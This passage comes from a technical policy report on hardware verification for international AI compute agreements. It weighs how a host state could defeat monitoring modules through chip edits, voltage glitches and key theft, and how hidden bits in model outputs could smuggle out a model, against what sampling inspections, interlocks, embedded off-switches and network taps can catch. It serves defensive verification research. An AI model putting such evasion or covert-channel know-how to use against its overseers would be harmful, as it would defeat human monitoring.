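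Tamper evidence also has to cover attacks that leave the chip unmarked, such as Muench's voltage glitch on the RP2350. Evidence of such an attack on the verification module would have to come from the enclosure. The designers could put the voltage regulator and clock inside it, where the host cannot manipulate them directly without making a hole, and have the module report unusual disturbances on the incoming power line. These measures work equally well at 28 nm and 7 nm, and they would do more than a smaller transistor to stop the cheapest known attacks.

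## How many chips must the host alter, and how likely is it to be caught?

The host needs specialists, laboratories and practice chips to find an attack that works, but it pays for these only once. It must then repeat the attack on every module it wants to defeat, and each repetition adds expense and another chance of exposure.

### What the host pays once and what it pays per chip

Laboratories that test bank cards and similar chips already rate the effort of developing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rating method from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls the two phases identification and exploitation. Identification ends with a script that would let a different attacker repeat the attack on another chip. Testers give points for the time, skill, equipment and other resources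 that each phase requires, then add them up. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a total of 15 or less earns the chip no rating, while 25 to 30 means it resists a "moderate" attacker.

Adding the phases together makes sense for bank cards, because a thief may give up if an attack takes too long to develop. A state can afford to continue. If it employed 200 specialists at $300,000 a year each, three years of work would cost $180 million. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100 accelerator, so a fleet of 100,000 would cost $3 billion. A smaller process node might lengthen the development work, but EAG Laboratories has already edited 7 nm chips for customers, so a state can expect to succeed eventually. Feature size therefore matters mainly through the second part of the bill:

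total cost = cost of developing the attack + (modules altered ÷ success rate) × cost of each attempt

Suppose the host wants to alter 1,000 modules and each attempt takes two laboratory days. An ion-beam machine with an operator typically costs $500 an hour, or $4,000 for an eight-hour day. The last column of the table is based on each machine working 250 days a year.

| | Attempts | Laboratory days | Cost | Modules ruined | Machines needed to finish in a year |
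|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days each, all succeed | 1,000 | 2,000 | $8 million | 0 | 8 |
| Two days each, half fail | 2,000 | 4,000 | $16 million | 1,000 | 16 |
| Twenty days each, all succeed | 1,000 | 20,000 | $80 million | 0 | 80 |
| Twenty days each, half fail | 2,000 | 40,000 | $160 million | 1,000 | 160 |

The longer times and the failures illustrate how a smaller node might affect the work, since there are no good public figures for success rates at each node. Even the worst case costs less than the assumed development work, but 160 machines and their operators would be harder to hide from foreign intelligence than eight.

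Higher costs could also push the host towards a different violation. At two days per module, the host pays $8,000 to free one accelerator from monitoring, much less than the price of another H100. At 20 days it pays $80,000, and might do better to buy accelerators secretly and run them in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat chooses the route with the lowest risk of detection. Making the chip harder to edit therefore stops helping the verifier once the host would do better to cheat another way.

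The number of modules ruined by failed edits may constrain the host more than the cost of editing. If 2% of 100,000 modules fail naturally each year, the verifier would expect 2,000 failures, usually give or take about 90 (two standard deviations, or 2 × √2,000). Another 1,000 failures in a year would be obvious. If half the host's edits fail, it ruins one module for each one it successfully alters. To stay within the normal range, it could therefore alter only about 90 modules a year, and altering 1,000 would take 11 years. The host could loosen this limit by damaging modules from the start, so that the verifier never learns the natural failure rate. The parties could make that harder by comparing failure rates in both countries. A smaller node therefore probably helps the verifier more by making edits fail than by making them expensive.

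### What a random sample can catch

Inspectors cannot take every module apart, so they choose some at random. Let N be the number of modules in service, m the number the host has altered, and s the number that inspectors examine. Let d be the chance that examining an altered module reveals the change. Each inspection then exposes the host with probability d·m/N. The host escapes only if all s inspections find nothing, so

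chance of catching the host ≈ 1 − (1 − d·m/N)^s

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a rearranged version of this formula to work out how many chips to inspect. It allows inspectors to pick the same module twice, so it slightly understates their chances. With 100,000 modules and 300 inspections, it gives:

| Modules altered (m) | Chance that an inspection reveals the change (d) | Chance of catching the host |
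|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |

The inspectors examine only 300 modules, or 0.3% of the total, but if the host has altered 1% of all the modules, the sample should contain about three altered ones.

The size of the violation determines m. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculates that a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,030 H100 accelerators for a year at full speed. If each accelerator had its own module, the host would have to alter about 4,030 modules, and 56 perfect inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit's own figure is 60 inspections, because accelerators in that scheme log evidence only occasionally, so an inspected one may have logged nothing useful.

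Inspectors could examine far more than 300 modules if each inspection were quick. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, and Baker reports that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year. Doubling s has nearly the same effect as doubling d, so a quick check of many modules can work better than a thorough check of a few. If the host had altered ten modules, inspecting 25,000 with a 10% chance of noticing each change would catch the host about 22% of the time, compared with 3% for the 300 perfect inspections.

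This arithmetic assumes that one missed change does not make the next miss more likely. The 78% in the table is right if d is 0.5 because dust hides half of all changes. If d is instead 0.5 because there is an even chance that the inspectors' method cannot detect the host's attack at all, the chance of catching the host is half of 95%, or about 48%. More inspections of the same kind would barely raise it.

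Inspectors also have to find the change in time. If 300 inspections are spread evenly over a year, there are 25 a month. If the host altered 1,000 modules on the first day, inspections that never missed an altered module would have a 22% chance of catching it within a month and a 53% chance within three. Later inspections could still find a permanent change, unless the host reported the altered modules as broken and removed them. Inspectors should therefore collect failed modules too, and examine a larger share of them than of working ones.

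### What an attack leaves behind

Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident. This is convincing for circuit edits, which leave holes and often new metal in the chip. The host could put the edited chip in a new package, which might hide the damage from an inspector who looked only at the outside, but one who opened the package would have a good chance of finding it. A laser pulse may leave no mark of its own, so inspectors might have to look for signs that someone had opened the package.

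An ion-beam attack on antifuse memory leaves either a missing module or a clone in its place as evidence. The value of d depends on whether the inspectors check the module's physical fingerprint or cut the chip open.

A voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse may leave no physical trace, as on the RP2350, so taking the chip apart would probably reveal nothing, whatever the size of its transistors. Failed attempts could still leave a record. If an attack works once in 10,000 tries and each try requires a restart, a module that counts restarts in write-once memory would record thousands of them.

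Larger features don't raise d much, because even at 28 nm the hole left by an edit is many times wider than the finest details an electron microscope can resolve. Inspectors should therefore be able to see the hole at any mature node, provided they look in the right place.

Larger features could help more against a clone in which the host has changed a few cells. Suppose d is the share of replaced cells that Puschner and colleagues found, which was three of six at 28 nm and all six at each larger node. If the host had installed 1,000 clones, each with one replaced cell, moving from 28 nm to 40 nm would raise the chance of catching the host from 78% to 95%. But doubling the sample to 600 would have the same effect, as would using the improved software of Dorschel and colleagues. These are rough estimates based on six cells per chip. A host could also bring d close to zero by using look-alike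 cells, unless the parties had banned them.

An older node can even reduce the number of chips inspected, because the same circuit covers more area and takes longer to photograph. At the speeds Puschner and colleagues achieved, one microscope running all year could photograph the transistor layers of about 350 chips with a million cells each at 28 nm, but fewer than 120 at 90 nm.

Larger features would do most to offset the host's advantage if they allowed a quick check of installed modules, because s could then rise from hundreds to tens of thousands. The obvious candidate is infrared inspection. It cannot resolve individual vias, but that might not be necessary, because EAG's method for editing small chips begins with a wide, shallow opening that a camera might be able to see at any node. This is an inference from the size of the opening, and the parties would have to test it on edited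 chips. If it worked, much of the benefit would come from leaving the back of the chip bare, which the parties could do at 28 nm.

### When one chip is enough

Harack and colleagues warn that sampling works only against violations that require many altered chips. If one altered chip is enough, they consider it infeasible to prevent the violation by inspecting finished chips. Their example is a device that lets an outsider into a protected group of accelerators and exposes large amounts of unencrypted data. If one device among 100,000 is altered, 300 perfect inspections have a 0.3% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, inspectors would have to examine 90,000 devices, all of which would be lost if the examination were destructive.

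Verification modules would have this weakness if they shared a secret. Under ENISA's method, an attack that reveals a master key common to every chip scores no points for exploitation, because the attack script already contains the key. ENISA also notes that a week-long attack on an individual card is useless if the operator cancels the card's key within days of its loss, but a key that works across the whole system may be worth a year's effort. Giving each module its own key removes this shared target, but a computer that approves software updates for every module would be another, so the parties should guard any such computer continuously.

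Altering ten modules is a less serious problem if the agreement limits large training runs, because ten accelerators add very little computing power. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as using thousands of advanced chips for several months, and sampling is good at catching violations of that size. Sampling is much less reassuring if the agreement forbids any use of a particular model, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that running an advanced model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

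### A host that fears exposure

Sampling doesn't physically stop the host from altering anything, so it protects the agreement only if the host cares about exposure. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* formalizes this idea for cryptographic protocols that let people who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" opponent, which follows the rules but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives, or a "malicious" one, which may break any rule. Assuming a semi-honest opponent often gives too little protection, and protecting against a malicious one takes a lot of computation.

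Aumann and Lindell placed the covert adversary between these two, and thought it described many business, political and diplomatic settings. Petrie and Aarne apply this category to a state under verification. Aumann and Lindell measured protection by a deterrence factor, ε (epsilon), the minimum chance that the other parties will detect an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation. The other party opens one at random to check it, and they use the remaining copy. This gives an ε of 1/2, which rises to 9/10 with ten copies. Some cheating will still succeed, and the cheater may then learn secrets or corrupt the result.

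*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this model to AI agreements. It argues that the threat of detection deters cheating when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > expected gain

If the chance of exposure is 95%, deterring the host requires that exposure make it lose about 5% more than it hopes to gain. If the chance is 78%, the loss has to be about 29% more than the gain. So with 1,000 altered modules, deterrence would weaken only modestly even if the choice of node halved d. If the chance is 3%, the loss has to be about 34 times the gain.

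The host will make this calculation with its own estimate of d, which could be wrong. If it has practised on copies and believes that inspectors cannot see its edits, it will not be deterred by a high true value of d, even though it will be caught. A state might also accept a 95% risk of being caught if it expected the agreement to collapse anyway, or thought that a few months' lead would be decisive. Aumann and Lindell expect a covert adversary to weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating.

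### Tampering or malfunction?

Deterrence is weaker if the host can blame a failed check on a malfunction. *A system overview* points out that the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the verifier's software. But if the verifier treats every failed check as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

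Even very rare faults add up across 100,000 modules. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one that found up to about one error per billion hours and another that found up to about 30. The modules would run for a combined 876 million hours a year, so these rates would produce between one and 26 errors annually. Small modules have little memory and would probably have fewer errors, but the parties should not assume there will be none.

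Inspections can also give false alarms. Suppose inspectors wrongly identify one genuine module in 1,000 as altered. If they examined 300 modules a year, they would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the host were honest. If the verifier initially saw a 5% chance that the host had altered 1,000 modules, one or more alarms in a year should raise that to only about 16%. A second sample of 300 would help a great deal, because it should contain about three altered modules if the suspicion is right, but would produce an average of only 0.3 false alarms if the host is honest. If the host had altered only one module, this pattern would not appear, so one suspicious chip could remain ambiguous indefinitely.

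Baker and colleagues call this second step a focused investigation, and suggest starting with a request for an explanation. Baker's study of nuclear inspections shows that such requests can be useful even when a state lies. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. If doubts remain, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks or, in an emergency, ask the host to switch off the suspected accelerators. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that the host cannot commit a major violation through many small ones that nobody can prove. *A system overview* recommends that the parties agree on the steps in advance, after testing the equipment to learn which faults are common.

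A verifier that is sure of its finding still has to convince other states. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling out cheaters* solves this problem for cryptographic protocols by giving the honest party a certificate that it can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a small chance of being caught would then deter cheating, because parties would fear public humiliation.

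A microscope produces no such certificate, and destructive inspection destroys the evidence. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, raises the question of whether inspectors could stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as proof. It also suggests examining chips in public, as in a vote recount, and secretly mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample to catch careless inspectors.

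Planted chips would also let the parties measure d. If a laboratory found all 30 planted changes, the parties could be about 95% confident that d was at least 0.9 for changes of that kind. Publishing the result would show the host what inspectors can detect. The workshop notes do not settle what should happen if the inspectors miss a planted chip or report one that nobody planted. The parties would also have to account for every altered chip they made, so that none ended up in a data centre.

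Proof that someone altered a module may not show who did it. The host government could blame a data-centre company or a technician. Baker and colleagues suggest making companies and governments responsible for reporting violations on their own premises or territory, since they should normally notice violations before an international verifier does. If inspectors found hundreds of altered modules that the host government had never reported, other states could reasonably suspect it of complicity.

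## Would a different design leave the host with less to gain from tampering?

The host gains from tampering with a verification module because the verifier depends on one small chip, held by the host, to learn what a much larger accelerator chip is doing. Designers could build the checks into the accelerator, so the host could not remove them without ruining the chip it wants to use. Or they could arrange the system so that neither side has to trust a chip the other side made.

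### Going around the module

The host could try to deceive an intact module by feeding it false measurements or moving it to an idle accelerator. How easily this works depends on what the module measures. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware. A module in the slot for a server's management controller would be easier to deceive, because the accelerator's main data does not pass through that slot. If the module compares several independent measurements, the host has to falsify all of them consistently.

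Smaller transistors do not prevent this kind of attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat the attestation of modern server processors through an external connection.

Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The two would share an enclosure, so the host would have to break into it to give the accelerator another connection. Interlocks could also encrypt the data that accelerators exchange, so that an accelerator separated from its interlock could not join a monitored cluster. It could still work with other separated accelerators.

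An interlock has to be fast, which makes an old process less suitable. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the wider network. A 28 nm interlock is feasible on the network connection, since Broadcom's Tomahawk, a 28 nm network switch from 2014, carried 400 gigabytes a second. But Tomahawk had billions of transistors, and inspectors would have much more to check in such an interlock than in a chip that reads a power sensor. The interlock could be simpler if it only read the passing data and left the encryption to other hardware.

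### Thousands of switches inside the accelerator

If the checks are inside the accelerator, the host has no connection to unplug. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each accelerator. Each block does a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right according to its address. It also holds a usage allowance, a number that starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the accelerator's results become useless.

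To get more allowance, a block generates a random 128-bit number, which the accelerator's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature with the authoriser's public key, which is permanently wired into the block, and increases its allowance. An old licence will not work again, because each request contains a new random number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new number has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one.

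The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the share taken up by 10,000 blocks would be

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

To defeat this design, the host has to disable most of the blocks in the accelerator while keeping the accelerator working. Petrie would place the security transistors right next to the ones that do the essential task, so that each edit risks breaking the accelerator. If the security module were separate, the host wouldn't need it for any work of its own, and altering one wire might be enough to defeat it.

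Suppose the host has to make 5,000 edits, each of which takes an hour and succeeds 99.9% of the time. The work would occupy an ion-beam machine for about seven months. At $500 an hour it would cost $2.5 million, more than 80 times the price of an H100, and the chance that all 5,000 edits succeed would be 0.7%. Nobody has measured these success rates, but even if edits were ten times faster and never failed, freeing one accelerator would cost $250,000, more than eight times the price of an H100.

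The host's better options are attacks that affect many blocks at once. Ten thousand copies of a circuit contain the same design mistakes, and most of the cheap attacks on the RP2350 exploited such mistakes. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different block designs in each chip. A voltage glitch also reaches the whole chip, so the blocks would make their checks at random times to keep one glitch from defeating them all. The host might also settle for a partly working accelerator. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with faulty sections switched off, so designers would have to make sure that freeing a few sections did not yield a useful chip.

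Ansari compares these scattered blocks with a single guarantee processor in an enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy but have no tamper-proof boundary around them. The single processor is easier to protect, but the host has only one thing to defeat. Ansari favours the enclosed processor for international verification but thinks both designs still need research and development. Petrie mainly considers a threat weaker than a state, a secret project with about $1 billion, and treats defending against a state as a more ambitious target.

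A verifier would learn less from the blocks than from a module that reports. Each licence permits a limited number of operations, so a verifier that issues the licences can cap the accelerators' total computing without relying on any report. But it would not learn what the computing was for. Whoever issues the licences can also withhold them, and Ansari considers that power the main objection to switching off accelerators remotely. Requiring several states to approve each licence helps only partly, because if approval has to be unanimous, any one of them can shut the accelerators down.

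### Who could inspect the accelerator?

The blocks protect the agreement only if the manufacturer built them as designed and left no path around them. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and taking apart a random sample of chips. But photographing one layer of a 14 nm chip would take a single microscope an estimated 23 days per square millimetre. At that rate, one layer of an H100, which measures about 800 square millimetres, would take 50 years, and the H100's smaller transistors would probably make it take longer. Inspectors could save nearly all of that time by photographing only the blocks, but then they could not tell whether the manufacturer had left a path around them.

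Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deep integration makes outside audits difficult. They suggest confining the checks to dedicated sections whose design the manufacturer could publish, which would help outsiders audit the checks but not the rest of the accelerator. Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral authorities could verify manufacturing while protecting firms' secrets, but these authorities would need access to the industry's most closely guarded plants.

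Trust in the maker matters most, and is hardest to justify, when the maker comes from the host state. If the United States is the host, American firms will have designed most of its accelerators, and a Chinese verifier would have to believe that those firms gave their government no way to unlock the accelerators. An American verifier would face the same problem with accelerators that China designs and makes. Using thousands of blocks gives little protection against a host that controlled the design file.

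The parties would also have to wait for new accelerators, because they could not add the blocks to those already in service. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on the new ones.

Transistor size matters a great deal in this design, but the parties can't choose it, because an accelerator made at 28 nm could not compete. Small transistors make inspection nearly impossible and each edit harder. The number of edits required probably protects the chip more than the difficulty of each one, since making 5,000 edits would be a huge task at any node.

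### Relying only on one's own chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a state should distrust any digital chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. In the draft's design, each side therefore relies on its own hardware and checks what the other side's hardware sends out.

The verifier installs its own device, a network tap, on the cables that connect a group of accelerators to the outside. For each batch of data that passes, the tap calculates a hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data. Nobody can recover the data from its hash. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes, and the host stores the data.

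The host has good reason to distrust a foreign device that handles its secrets, so an optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap transmits. The host calculates the same hashes from its own records and confirms that the tap is sending nothing else. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so a device belonging to the host receives the signal and retransmits it. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which checks that the host's device did not change any hashes.

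Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these contain no logic. A common type is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. In the draft, the other parts that both sides inspect are one-way optical links and the enclosures around the equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to random numbers. Network messages contain fields that need unpredictable values, and whichever side chose those values could use them to smuggle out information. In their gateway, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. The gateway uses a combination of the two, so neither side controls the result.

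Later, the verifier picks hashes at random to check, and the host must supply the matching data to a set of isolated computers in the host's data centre. The draft calls for at least three, with one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by an outside party. Each repeats the recorded computation and tests it against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree. The computers need not be fast, because a small trusted chip can pass the inputs to an untrusted accelerator without revealing the answer the host claimed, then compare the two answers.

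*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar architecture, in which the verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. Better predictions leave less room in the output for the results of hidden work.

Sampling records is much easier than sampling chips, because checking a record doesn't destroy it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

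### What the host could still attack

This arrangement gives both sides less to gain from a Trojan. The verifier could hide one in its tap and the host could hide one in its accelerators, but the host sees everything the tap sends out, and the tap records the accelerators' traffic. The verifier also doesn't have to publish the tap's design or make the tap on a process that the host can run, so clones and practice copies would be harder to make, though not impossible.

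But the tap is in the host's building. If the host switches it off, the hashes stop and the verifier notices. If the host takes control of it or steals its signing key, the host can submit hashes of an invented record. To pass an audit, that record would have to consist of permitted computations with correct results, and producing enough of them to account for thousands of accelerators would take a lot of computing. The host could use less computing by claiming that the accelerators were idle, but the verifier could check that claim against the site's electricity use.

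Physical protection therefore remains essential, and the draft's continuous monitoring also covers the cables attached to each tap. The draft leaves open how to power the taps securely, which matters because a tap that runs on the host's electricity may be vulnerable to voltage glitches at any node.

The host could also send information around the tap by radio or along the power lines, or hide it in traffic that the tap records. AI models often choose among several plausible words at random, and small rounding differences make exact replay difficult, so a checker has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a word or part of a word. For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden traffic would be

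200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, without tampering with any chip. They estimate that faking hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day. They reach the 40 million figure by assuming that every accelerator is fully busy and that the host controls all the outputs. Exact replay would reduce it sharply, and they cite recent software that makes models' outputs reproducible with little loss of speed.

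Even a perfect tap on the outside cables only makes the results of forbidden computing hard to get out, and does not prevent the computing itself. A host that could use the results inside the building might need to extract very little. The tap also does not help with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of the draft on the forum LessWrong, objected that both sides would still need a trustworthy way to track chips. The reply accepted the point but treated it as a separate and largely political problem.

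The draft may also be stricter about inspected chips than necessary. It notes that arms-control researchers had some success with extremely minimal custom chips, and a chip that reads one sensor and signs a few numbers might be minimal enough. Cankaya and colleagues say that their alternative, a gateway, also still needs experimental validation, though they expect a demonstration to take a small team only a few months.

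Joint inspection was the main reason to choose a mature node, but in this design it no longer depends on transistor size. Each state can use the most advanced process it trusts, and the verifier may prefer a smaller node for its tap because smaller transistors are harder for the host to edit. A state without advanced plants could still make the small comparison chips at 28 nm. Those chips would be somewhat less resistant to tampering, but the guards and cameras would have to provide most of the protection at any node.

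### Several chips that have to agree

The parties could keep the module but put several chips in it, each from a different maker, like the three voting processors that Petrie and Aarne suggest. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, 2017) describes a related design called Myst, which combines ordinary commercial chips so that the system stays secure even if several are faulty or malicious. It uses threshold cryptography, which divides a secret key into shares so that a chosen minimum number of chips must work together to produce a signature.

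This works well against a maker, because one Trojan is not enough to forge a report. Protection against the host depends on how many chips have to take part. The table assumes that the host gets one attempt at each of three chips, that the attempts succeed or fail independently, and that a failed attempt destroys that chip's share.

| Chance of extracting the secret from one chip | One chip holds the whole key | Any two of three chips can sign | All three chips must sign |
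|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 73% |

If the host usually succeeds in stealing a chip's key, a system in which any two of three chips can sign is slightly easier to defeat than a single chip, because the host can fail on one chip and still get the two keys it needs. Requiring all three chips to sign makes theft harder, but then any one maker, or an ordinary breakdown in one chip, can stop the module from reporting. Using chips with different designs would also force the host to develop several attacks, unless the chips shared a weak component such as the RP2350's antifuse memory.

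Cryptographers have developed schemes in which the chips regularly replace their shares without changing the public key. Shares stolen before a replacement cannot be combined with shares stolen after it. If the chips replaced their shares every few hours, a host that needed a day to extract each one would have to attack the chips simultaneously.

Voting cannot correct a false measurement. If all three chips read the same sensor and the host makes that sensor give a false reading, all three will produce the same wrong answer.

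Petrie and Aarne also suggest programmable chips, whose wiring the parties could configure after manufacture. The maker would not know which part of the chip would hold the key, and the chip's regular structure might make it easier to inspect. But Krachenfels and colleagues used a laser to read a key from a programmable chip, and its large, widely spaced registers made this easier. A programmable chip may therefore protect better against the maker but leave the key more exposed to the host.

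Larger transistors matter less with several chips, since each side can rely on the chip it made. The chips could even be made on different process nodes. Smaller transistors would still make each chip's key share harder to extract, but requiring all the chips to sign could easily help more.

### Chips with nothing worth stealing

An attestation key stolen from a chip remains usable after the chip is gone. Petrie's blocks avoid this by storing only a public key. The authoriser keeps the matching private key outside the host's territory, although anyone who stole it could license every accelerator that accepts it.

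Some of Petrie's alternative blocks store secrets in antifuses in case public-key cryptography fails. Even these secrets are poor targets for an attack that destroys the chip. If each secret unlocks only its own accelerator, the host would have to destroy that accelerator to learn its secret.

But a block without a secret cannot prove which chip it belongs to. The host could request licences for a hidden accelerator in the name of a declared one, and the authoriser could limit only the total it licensed. Petrie suggests that later versions could sign a log of the work they had permitted, but each block would then need a private key, which the host could try to steal.

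Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying accelerators by small physical differences in their hardware instead of by a stored key, which someone with physical access might extract. Their method recognised accelerators with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. To rely on it against a state, a verifier would need to know how hard a fingerprint is to imitate, and SRAM fingerprints have been copied. A fingerprint also identifies only the accelerator, so it can't show that a report about the accelerator's work is true.

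A verification module could instead use a short-lived key. Inspectors might visit every 90 days, watch the module create a new key and record the matching public number. A stolen key would then work for at most 90 days. The module should not introduce its next key by signing it with the current one, because a host that had stolen the current key could introduce its own. If the module kept the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, the host could not read it by the ion-beam method that worked on the RP2350's antifuses. The host would have to attack the module while the module was running, and inspectors would have to visit again after any power cut.

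A network tap could do without a signing key if the verifier controlled the entire cable from the tap to its own equipment. The parties would then have to guard the cable as carefully as the chip. Larger transistors would no longer make a key easier to steal, but they could still make it easier to alter the circuit that calculates the hashes.
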